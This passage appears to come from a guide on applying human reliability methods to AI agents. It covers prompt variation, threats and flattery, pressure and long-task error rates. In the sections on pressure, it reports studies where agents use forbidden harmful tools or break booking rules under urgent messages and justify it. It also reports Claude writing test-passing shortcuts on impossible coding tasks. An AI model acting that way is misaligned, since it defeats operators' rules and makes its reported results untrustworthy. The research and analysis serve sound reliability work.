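| Errors in 200 runs | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
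| Error rate | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 6% | 10% |

The average error rate, p, is 5%. The six rates would differ a little even if the prompts were equally good, because each comes from a limited number of runs, n. Approximately:

variance of the observed rates = variance between prompts + p(1 − p) ÷ n

The observed variance is 8 squared percentage points. Variation between runs accounts for 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200, or about 2.4 squared percentage points. The remaining 5.6 is the estimated variance between prompts, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. A prompt from a seventh employee could plausibly have an error rate from under 1% to about 10%. An analyst who tested only prompt A would have reported an error rate of 2%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.5% to 5%, and would have had no warning of prompt F's error rate.

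As with test invoices, adding new prompts improves the precision of the estimate more than repeating the same ones. The standard error of the 5% average is about 1.2 points, and more runs of the same six prompts could never bring it below about 1 point. Dividing the 1,200 runs among 60 prompts, 20 runs each, would reduce it to about 0.7 points.

Suppose that prompts A, B and C include a rule that a difference of one cent is acceptable, while D, E and F omit it. The average error rates are 3% with the rule and 7% without it. The missing rule looks like a defect in a procedure that multiplies the error rate by about 2.3. With only six prompts, however, the pattern could be chance. If the rule made no difference, the three prompts that contain it would still have the three lowest rates one time in 20, and an analyst who looks for a shared feature afterwards will usually find one. The analyst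 should therefore write new prompts with and without the rule and measure again. If the gap returns, the rule is a performance shaping factor. Any remaining differences between prompts that contain the same information belong in the uncertainty range.

Schneier and Sanders suggested combining answers to several wordings, which can reduce this uncertainty but has drawbacks. On one dataset, Subasic and colleagues accepted a rating only if more than half of the five versions of the prompt agreed on it. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.42 for the original prompt to 0.63. Part of the gain may come from dropping the disputed cases, and they did not check whether asking the same question five times would have done as well. Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase a question before answering it. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers, but GPT-3.5's share of wrong answers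 also rose, from about 40% to 68%, because it less often declined to answer.

An organisation that writes its own prompt can test several versions, choose one and keep it unchanged, and then needs only the error rate for that version. It cannot control what customers type, so tests of an agent that deals with the public should use wordings from real messages, including misspelt ones.

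## Stress, threats and pressure

Real messages to an agent can be angry, flattering or desperate, as well as misspelt. A threat may make a human operator perform worse, and most human reliability methods include a multiplier for stress. Whether an analysis of agents needs one too depends on what "stress" means for an agent, and on whether the analyst wants to predict wrong results or broken rules.

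### Stress multipliers for people

SPAR-H multiplies the error probability by 2 for high stress and by 5 for extreme stress. It has a separate multiplier for available time, which is 10 when there is barely enough. In THERP, the adjustment for stress also depends on the operator's experience and on whether the task is step-by-step or dynamic. In a dynamic task, the operator has to keep track of several things at once and decide between them.

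| Stress in THERP | Skilled, step-by-step | Skilled, dynamic | Novice, step-by-step | Novice, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Optimum | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Moderately high | × 2 | × 5 | × 4 | × 10 |
| Extremely high | × 5 | fixed at 0.25 | × 10 | fixed at 0.50 |

For dynamic tasks under extreme stress, THERP sets the error probability directly at 0.25 instead of using a multiplier. This figure draws largely on two American military studies, one of bomber crews in emergencies and one of recruits who wrongly believed they were in danger.

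THERP also doubles the error probability when stress is very low, because it assumes that people perform best under moderate stress. Textbooks usually call this the Yerkes-Dodson law and draw it as an upside-down U. The evidence for it is weaker than its name suggests. In 1908, Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to enter a white box rather than a black one by giving them an electric shock for each wrong choice. Stronger shocks made the mice learn faster when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but medium shocks worked best when the boxes were hard to tell apart. Each condition had only a few mice, and the experiment measured how fast they learned, not how well they did something they already knew. The psychologist Karl Teigen showed in 1994 how later writers had replaced "shock" with motivation, arousal, anxiety and finally stress. Studies of people at work have more often found that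 performance simply falls as stress rises.

HEART comes closest to separating operators' feelings from their circumstances. In its original version, high emotional stress multiplies the error probability by at most 1.3, while time shortage multiplies it by up to 11. Two other conditions concern the temptation to cut corners: a conflict between immediate and long-term objectives (up to 2.5) and an incentive to use more dangerous procedures (up to 2).

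Agents, like human operators, can face two kinds of stress. Verbal framing is emotional, threatening or urgent language that leaves the task itself unchanged, as when a manager adds "my job depends on this" to a request to pay an invoice. Situational pressure consists of real obstacles that make it harder to complete the task within the rules. If the approval service is down and the supplier's deadline is an hour away, the agent can pay on time only by skipping the approval. Either kind of stress might lead the agent to pay the wrong amount, which is a loss of accuracy, or to pay without approval, which breaks a rule. Researchers have mostly measured the effect of verbal framing on accuracy and the effect of situational pressure on rule-breaking, so their results can't be combined into a single estimate of how stress affects agents.

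### Emotional and threatening prompts

The idea that emotional language improves a model's answers spread with EmotionPrompt, a technique from *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023). The user adds a sentence such as "This is very important to my career" to a prompt. In a follow-up, *The Good, The Bad, and Why* (2024), Li, Wang and colleagues tried 21 such sentences on 50 tasks with models including Llama 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They report average improvements of 13.88% in language understanding and 11.76% in reasoning. Distressing sentences, such as one about a friend's death, lowered performance by 10.13% and 12.30%, respectively.

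One of Li and colleagues' own experiments casts doubt on the emotional explanation. They averaged Llama 2's numerical representations of the encouraging sentences and converted the average back into text. This produced unreadable word fragments, yet adding them to prompts could also improve performance. Li and colleagues compare this to triggering dopamine in the brain. A simpler explanation is that extra text can change a model's output whether or not it expresses an emotion.

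Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *StressPrompt*, tested whether language models follow the Yerkes-Dodson curve. They wrote 100 prompts describing situations that varied in stressfulness, and 20 people rated the stress in each from 1 to 10. The researchers then gave the prompts to seven models as standing instructions before a range of tests. They concluded that models, like people, do best under moderate stress. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for two of the models.

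| Model and test | Ordinary prompt | Stress level 1 | Stress level 5 | Stress level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), general knowledge | 35.1 | 27.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), mathematics | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Phi-3 mini, general knowledge | 70.3 | 69.8 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| Phi-3 mini, mathematics | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

Llama 3's score on general knowledge doubled between stress levels 1 and 5, probably because some of the stressful prompts happened to fix a problem in the set-up that had kept the model from giving answers the software could score. Its score at level 1 was 27.5%, which is close to guessing on a test with four options per question, and Meta, which developed the model, had reported about 68% on the same test. Phi-3 mini, which had no such trouble, scored about the same at every level. Even for Llama 3, accuracy barely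 fell at the highest stress, so the results look more like a step than an upside-down U.

The Wharton School group that had compared "Please" with "I order you to" later ran a more careful test. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave five models 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. They asked each question 25 times with a plain prompt and 25 times with each of eight additions to the prompt. Some additions were threats to punch the model, kick a puppy or report the model to human resources. Others were offers to tip a thousand or a trillion dollars.

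Neither threats nor tips had a meaningful effect on average. Of the 80 comparisons with the plain prompt, 15 were statistically significant. Chance would produce about four, so some of the effects were probably real, but they went in both directions and depended on the model. A story about a mother who needed cancer treatment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on the engineering questions by almost 10 percentage points. An email threatening to shut the model down sharply lowered the accuracy of two Gemini models, because they responded to the email instead of answering the question. Such an email might distract an operator too, but an operator would be unlikely to reply to it and forget the task.

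Meincke and colleagues also report that accuracy on single questions rose by up to 36 points or fell by up to 35, with no way to predict which would happen. These extremes are weaker evidence than they seem. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 attempts will differ by 36 points or more by chance in more than 1% of comparisons, and the study allowed thousands of comparisons. The group's earlier experiment, with 100 attempts per wording, is better evidence that wording affects accuracy on individual questions.

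### Does rudeness help?

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) attracted attention by contradicting the usual advice to be polite. Dobariya and Kumar wrote 50 multiple-choice questions with ChatGPT's help and put a polite or rude opening before each. GPT-4o's accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones.

With 50 questions, a difference of 4 percentage points is two questions. The researchers ran each version ten times and found the difference statistically significant, but repeating the same questions gives little evidence that it would hold for others. Earlier work by Yin and colleagues, which Dobariya and Kumar discuss, found that very rude prompts made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 less accurate.

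The pattern did not recur when Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a longer paper also titled *Mind Your Tone*, reran the 50 questions in February 2026. GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts, 80.4% with neutral ones and 82.6% with very rude ones. Either OpenAI had changed the model or the original ranking was partly luck. In both cases, an analyst who had derived a multiplier from the first experiment would have had to discard it within months.

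The longer paper also covers 570 questions from 57 subjects and adds two extreme tones. The flattering prompts describe the model as the greatest of human inventions, and the threatening ones include a threat to destroy it if it answers incorrectly. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
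| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

Compared with the neutral prompt, threats raised the error rate to about 1.6 times its level for GPT-5 nano, 1.2 times for Flash Lite and 1.1 times for GPT-4o, but lowered it to about 0.9 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The increases for the two smallest models are too large to dismiss as noise. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that hostile language may divert some models' effort into safety checks and make others reason for longer, but they call this speculative. The prompts in the 50-question test told the model to answer with a single letter and not explain, which is unlike how an agent works.

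Other replications mostly found small effects. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o answered 88.6% of 570 questions correctly after flattery and 89.0% after rudeness. Both scores are about 8 points higher than in the table, so the questions or the rest of the set-up evidently mattered far more than the tone. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very polite, neutral and very rude prompts on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. According to Dobariya and Kumar, it found that rudeness significantly reduced the accuracy of the GPT and Llama models on some humanities subjects but had comparatively little effect on Gemini.

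The broadest replication concerns the user's emotions, not insults or praise aimed at the model. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put sentences expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks, and tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Accuracy usually stayed close to what it was without these sentences, especially in mathematics and medicine, but varied more on questions about social situations. On medical questions, changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made only a modest further difference. Sentences written by people produced the same general pattern as those written by GPT-4o.

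Zhao and colleagues got more reliable gains by training a small program to choose an emotion for each question. This suggests that emotional wording has some effect on individual questions, but an analyst could not use the result to predict how a new customer would influence an agent. Most of these replications appeared in 2026, but they used models from 2024 and 2025. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of tone on the leading models of late 2026.

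### When the permitted route fails

Language about stress affects agents' accuracy less than obstacles affect whether they follow rules. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents simulated jobs in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and managing AI systems. Each agent had a permitted tool and a forbidden one that would do the same job but cause harm. Its instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm. The permitted tool always returned an error, and the agent learned that the fault was in the underlying system, so changing the call would not help.

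The researchers then sent up to twelve increasingly urgent messages. A series about time might begin with an automated notification of a distant deadline and end with a senior executive writing less than an hour before it. Other series concerned money, scarce computing resources, the agent's possible replacement, an offer of more power, or weak supervision. The researchers combined each of the 979 scenarios with all six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tests. The table shows the percentage of tests in which the agent used the forbidden tool, for six of the twelve models, and the average for all twelve. In the last column, the tool had a harmless-sounding name, but the warning about it was unchanged.

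| Model | No pressure messages | With pressure messages | Ratio | With pressure and a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 4.8 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 3.4 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 9.8 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 21.0 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 2.1 | 84.3 |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion parameters) | 57.8 | 75.2 | 1.3 | 80.0 |
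| Average of all twelve | 18.6 | 46.9 | 2.5 | 64.2 |

These increases are far larger than the changes in accuracy from threats. Using the forbidden tool also differs from an ordinary error because the models could generally identify the tool as forbidden. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use it, the answer was "no" more than 99% of the time.

The ratios are not clean measurements of pressure, however. An agent in the baseline condition had up to 12 turns in which to use the forbidden tool. Each pressure message gave it up to 12 more, for a maximum of 156. Suppose that GPT-4o had the same 4.7% chance of breaking the rule at each of the 13 stages, whatever the messages said. The probability of at least one violation would be:

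1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³ = 0.47

This is almost exactly the observed rate of 46.1%. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half its observed rate, so the messages probably did influence that model. It gives 25% for o3, more than twice the observed rate. The calculation is crude because it assumes equal, independent chances when some scenarios are more tempting than others, but it shows how much of the increase could come from extra opportunities.

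Sehwag and colleagues argue that the messages themselves trigger violations, because more than 90% of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after a message. But GPT-4o also gave up on the task at 52% of the stages, and each time its next chance to act came right after a new message. Sending twelve neutral reminders to a control group would have separated the effect of pressure from the effect of being asked again.

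The permitted tool also failed in the baseline condition, so the experiment measures the effect of adding urgent messages to an existing obstacle, not the effect of the obstacle alone. But unlike an insult or a plea, the messages describe negative consequences that would matter to a decision if they were real.

### Violations with reasons

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) defines pressure as what builds up as an agent runs out of permitted ways to reach its goal. Jiang and Tang adapted 1,000 tasks from three agent benchmarks and a set of medical cases so that the user's goal conflicted with a rule. In one task, the agent has to get someone to Tokyo by 9:00 without using air travel. It searches for trains, finds that the fastest arrives five hours late, tries alternatives, and then books a flight as an "exception". In the low-pressure version, which leaves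 out the urgent language, it finds the same problem and declines.

The researchers checked each step against the applicable rules. The table shows the share of checks that the agents failed, calculated from the reported adherence rates. Goal success includes goals reached by breaking a rule and, for impossible tasks, properly explained refusals. The last column shows how far the agent argued for overriding a rule in its written reasoning, from 0 for a firm refusal to 5 for a full justification.

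| Model | Failed checks, low pressure | Failed checks, high pressure | Ratio | Goal success, low to high pressure | Rationalization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 67.8% | 1.2 | 13.1% to 9.2% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.2% | 67.2% | 1.2 | 12.2% to 11.6% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 56.9% | 60.3% | 1.1 | 48.1% to 50.0% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.8% | 53.2% | 1.7 | 66.3% to 58.5% | 4.4 |
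| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 45.5% | 1.6 | 60.9% to 69.0% | 4.6 |

Jiang and Tang conclude that agents sacrifice safety to reach their goals and that stronger reasoning makes this worse, because capable models construct arguments for breaking the rules while weaker ones lose track of the rules. The first conclusion fits GPT-4o, which reached more of its goals under pressure, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which broke more rules and reached fewer goals.

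The second conclusion should distinguish how often models break rules from how they explain breaking them. The two most capable models had the largest increases in failed checks and the highest rationalization scores, but they still failed fewer checks under high pressure than the other three. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan raised its rationalization score from 4.6 to 4.8 and its failed checks from 45.5% to 47.1%. Asking Qwen3-32B to do the same raised its score from 3.2 to 3.8 but slightly reduced its failed checks. GPT-4o assigned all the rationalization scores, including its own, though three human annotators agreed with it on 92.3% of a sample of 300. In Sehwag and colleagues' experiment, general capability was almost uncorrelated with the tendency to break rules, and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, broke them least often.

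Jiang and Tang also tried filtering out the pressure. One call to the model condensed the user's request and the error messages into a neutral summary, and a second call planned the task from the summary alone. Under high pressure, this reduced the share of checks that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed from 53.2% to 44.2%, but GPT-4o's share fell only from 45.5% to 43.9%. For GPT-4o, most of the increase in failures under pressure apparently came from the conflict in the task, which calmer wording doesn't remove, rather than from the urgent language.

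### Desperation inside a model

Stress in people involves physical changes that affect attention and memory. A language model has no body, but it has learned from a great deal of writing about people under stress. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions internally and whether these representations affect its behavior.

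They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each one, the model wrote twelve short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character felt that emotion. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For each emotion, they then calculated:

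emotion vector = average activation for stories about that emotion − average activation across all the emotions

To reduce the influence of features unrelated to emotion, the researchers removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text. They also checked that the vectors responded to meaning and not just to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to a dangerous level, while the rest of the message stayed the same.

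Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, describes coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly. One asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model identified a mathematical property that all the test lists shared, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would not work on other lists. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failed attempt, peaked as the model considered cheating and subsided once the tests passed. The model was then steered, which means that a multiple of a vector was added to its activations while it worked. Across a set of similar tasks, steering towards "desperate" made cheating more common, and steering towards "calm" made it less common.

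This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the representation directly and the behaviour changed as a result. It may also explain why repeated failure might lead to more rule-breaking than an insult does. But steering is artificial, so its effect does not show how much an ordinary deadline or failed test would increase cheating. The tasks also could not be completed honestly, so they do not measure accuracy.

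The finding does not mean that Claude gets stressed as an operator does. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, which may be the emotion of a character in a story. A history of failures can still influence the model, because it can refer back to earlier text. The researchers also emphasise that their results do not imply that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that the representations change Claude's output without the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that characterise emotion in living things. Those shifts are much of the reason why human methods predict that a frightened operator will misread a gauge.

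Emotional language in an agent's reasoning is also an unreliable warning sign. Turning down the "calm" vector made the model cheat more often, with outbursts in capital letters. Turning up "desperate" increased cheating by about as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. A supervisor can often see that a colleague is under strain, but someone reading an agent's log might not notice anything wrong.

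### Whether to use a stress multiplier

An analyst estimating agents' accuracy has no good reason to apply a general stress multiplier. The effects of threats in Dobariya and Kumar's larger test range from a small improvement to about 60% more errors, depending on the model. HEART's multiplier of 1.3 for emotional stress lies within that range, but so does 1, which means no effect, and the measurements don't support THERP's penalty for too little stress. If an agent deals with the public, the analyst can include angry and desperate messages among the test wordings and treat the differences in accuracy as part of the uncertainty. A small model that reacts strongly to threats, as GPT-5 nano did, may need its own factor until the developer updates it.

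Rule-keeping is different because pressure mostly made agents break rules more often, and the increases were often large enough to matter. But the ratios in Sehwag and colleagues' experiment run from 1.3 to 21, so no single multiplier would suit all agents. Applying the average of 2.5 to Qwen 3's baseline violation rate of 57.8% would also give an impossible probability of about 145%. It is safer to measure the violation rate directly in each situation the agent is likely to meet.

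For the invoice agent, that means testing plain and urgent messages, each with the approval service working and failing. All four conditions need the same number of messages and turns, so that extra opportunities for error aren't mistaken for an effect of pressure. The analyst should count wrong amounts and unapproved payments separately, because the same conditions may affect one and not the other. If the payment system blocks any invoice without approval, the rate of unapproved payments no longer depends on how the agent responds to pressure, and the analyst can concentrate on late and incorrect payments.

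## Fatigue and long tasks

Human reliability methods also have multipliers for tiredness. An agent does not get tired, but its error rate may still rise over a long task, such as processing 500 invoices. The causes and remedies differ from those for a human operator.

### Vigilance and long shifts

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth devised a test in which a pointer moved around a blank clock face in regular steps and occasionally made a double step, which participants had to report. Sessions lasted about two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for that long. Participants missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about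 a quarter after that.

People tend to detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, it typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the decline in the first 15, and it comes earlier in harder tasks. *Beyond detection rate* warns that the share of signals detected is an incomplete measure. A watchkeeper who reports fewer signals may have become worse at recognising them or only more reluctant to report them, and an investigator needs to count false alarms as well as misses to tell which.

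Long shifts have a measurable but smaller effect. *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries* compared hospital employees' shifts around the time of an injury with their own shifts at other times. The odds of an injury were 1.23 times as high during shifts of 12 hours or more, and 1.33 times as high during a shift that followed a night shift, but no higher during the night shift itself. Night work shortens sleep and increases sleepiness, as *How to schedule night shift work* explains, which may be why the risk appears on the next shift. Injuries are only a rough guide to errors, because many errors hurt nobody.

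In a well-known 1997 study, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid reported that people who had been awake for 17 hours did about as badly on a test of hand-eye coordination as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. After 24 hours, they did about as badly as people with a level of 0.10%.

HEART's original multipliers are comparatively small. It multiplies the error probability by up to 1.1 for disrupted sleep, by 1.1 for the first half-hour of monotonous work, and by 1.05 for each hour after that. A multiplier based on Mackworth's figures would be about 1.7 for missed signals after the first half-hour. SPAR-H multiplies the error probability by 5 if something such as fatigue degrades an operator's fitness for duty.

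### What changes during a run

Nothing like fatigue carries over from one run of an agent to the next. Every run starts from the same parameters (weights), and using the model doesn't change them. With the same prompt and tools, the 500th run has the same probability of error as the first. Some agents save notes and read them at the start of a later run, so a wrong note can cause repeated errors, but this is more like a wrong entry in a shift logbook than like fatigue.

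A model's weights don't change during a run, but text accumulates in its context window. Any decline in performance during the run must therefore come from that text or from the task becoming harder. For an agent, the equivalent of a human operator's hours on shift is the number of tokens or steps since the run began.

Longer inputs can worsen a model's performance even when it can find all the information it needs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. As the input grew, performance fell by 13.9% to 85%, even with perfect retrieval and inputs well within the length the models were supposed to handle. Performance dropped similarly when the relevant evidence came immediately before the question, so distance from the evidence can't fully explain the decline.

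Models also follow instructions less well when they receive them a piece at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split instructions from existing tests across several messages. The first message gave the general aim and each later one added a single detail, as when a manager asks for invoices to be paid and later mentions the exceptions. Performance was 39% lower on average than with the complete instruction. Models did nearly as well as on the original when the same pieces arrived in one message, so most of the drop came from spreading them over several messages. Models tended to commit to an early guess about what the user wanted and then failed to recover from it.

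### Which errors increase

We might expect a tired operator to get worse at most things. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested whether the same happens to a model over a long task, using a ledger of 400 records. For each record, Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had to add two numbers, copy a code, write how many records it had processed so far, and say whether the code had appeared before. Serval scored each task separately over 20 episodes.

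| Part of the task | Before step 200 | After step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| First error in recognising duplicates, per step | 0.0019 | 0.011 |
| New codes wrongly reported as duplicates | 1 in 3,860 | 39 in 3,740 |
| Missed duplicates from 5 or 40 steps earlier | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
| Errors in the running count | 0 | 0 |

Errors in adding and copying stayed between about 0.004 and 0.005 per step throughout the episode, although the data do not rule out a moderate increase. The model was no worse at spotting recent duplicates late in the episode. Its extra errors were missed duplicates from 150 or 300 steps back, which could only occur late, and false alarms, which became more common as the list of earlier codes grew. These errors seem to come more from the growing amount to remember than from fatigue.

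The model kept a perfect running count until Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The count then went wrong in all 20 episodes, while any effect on adding and copying was too small to detect. In another experiment, Serval secretly replaced one count in the model's history with a number 10 too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 episodes and never corrected it.

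### Errors that lead to more errors

The model's own earlier errors are another cause of decline. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with an assigned number. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of this group, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, had made an error in more than half of its attempts.

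Some decline is inevitable because small risks accumulate. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and any error is final, the number of steps at which it has a 50% chance of a perfect record is:

number of steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

If every step has the same independent chance of error, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, the figure is 693 steps. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, they put a chosen share of wrong answers into the model's history and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, three very large models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen 3) were still nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.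 Larger models handled long histories better but were no less susceptible to their own errors.

Training models to reason before answering removed the effect. At turn 100, Qwen 3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The number was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while DeepSeek-V3 completed no more than six when it had to answer directly.

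Most leading agents now reason before they act, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them than these experiments suggest, though it may not have disappeared. Sinha and colleagues also found it in more realistic agent benchmarks, including GAIA. In addition, an agent that has taken a wrong action can't always ignore its history, because the action may have changed a file or a database.

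### Imitating tired people

Language models learn from text that people wrote, sometimes while tired, so a model might in principle do worse on a long task because a tired person would. The evidence above gives little support to this as a main cause. If the models had been imitating a tired person, their accuracy should have fallen by turn 100 even with a correct history, but in the very large models it barely did. Self-conditioning may be a different kind of imitation, because the most likely continuation of a page of wrong sums is another wrong sum, whether or not the writer was tired.

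In December 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, and some suggested it had learned that people do less work before the holidays. The closest thing to a direct test was an informal one by a developer, Rob Lynch. He found that the model wrote slightly shorter answers when its prompt gave a date in December rather than May, but an attempt to reproduce the difference failed. A proper experiment would keep the context the same length and change only a sentence stating how long the agent had been working.

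### The half-life model

Experiments with sums and ledgers control task length precisely, but the tasks are artificial. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead uses software tasks and measures their length by how long they take human experts. It defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon refers to human working time, not the agent's running time, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete.

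Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in human time. This chance is known as the hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

success probability = 2^(−task length ÷ half-life)

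An agent with a half-life of two hours would succeed on 84% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. For a 99% success rate, tasks would have to be under two minutes long. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from a failed one.

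People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours and still more than 20% at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give 0.4%. (Ord's text says 6.25%, but under a constant hazard each doubling of task length squares the success rate, and three doublings from 50% give 0.4%.) People may be better at correcting errors, or the data may combine experts of different ability, in which case the least able fail early and the successes on long tasks come from the most able.

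In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted a reanalysis that had added a second parameter, k:

success probability = 2^(−(task length ÷ 50% horizon)^k)

If k is 1, this is the original formula. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the hazard rises, as it would with fatigue. The estimates were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. With a 50% horizon of two hours in each case, they imply:

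| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

For safety engineers, the most important difference is on short tasks. With k at 0.6, the longest task an agent could complete 99% of the time would take a person about six seconds, rather than two minutes. The curve that METR uses fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the curve with k at 0.6, so nobody knows how long a task can be before an agent becomes unreliable by industrial standards.

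### Does the hazard really fall?

A falling hazard would mean that agents become less likely to fail the longer they work, which is the opposite of fatigue and of what Serval and Sinha and colleagues measured. But differences between tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of eight. Success would drop by 29% between trivial tasks and one-hour tasks, but by only 9% between seven-hour and eight-hour tasks. Ord raised this possibility in 2025.

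In METR's data, tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt at about a third and failed in every attempt at another third. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, an agent given METR's usual six attempts at each would succeed every time on only a few per cent of the tasks in this range.

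Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's can't show a falling hazard, and used repeated runs to get around the problem. An agent that completes a two-hour task twice gets through four hours of work. If the hazard is constant within each task, success in both runs of a two-hour task should be as common as success in one run of a four-hour task, however much the tasks differ from one another. If the hazard is highest at the start, succeeding twice should be rarer, because the agent has to get through the riskiest part twice.

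Zhao found no statistical support for a falling hazard in any model in METR's public data. The results suggested a rising hazard for the five most capable models in the first data release, including GPT-5 and o3. The results from the second release were less clear. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the finding held for none of the ten leading models. The method also assumes that runs are independent and that long tasks vary in difficulty as much as short ones do. The data can't confirm either assumption. A hazard can also rise without the agent deteriorating, because the later steps of a long task may be harder. Separating these two explanations would require testing the same task at several lengths.

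### Current time horizons

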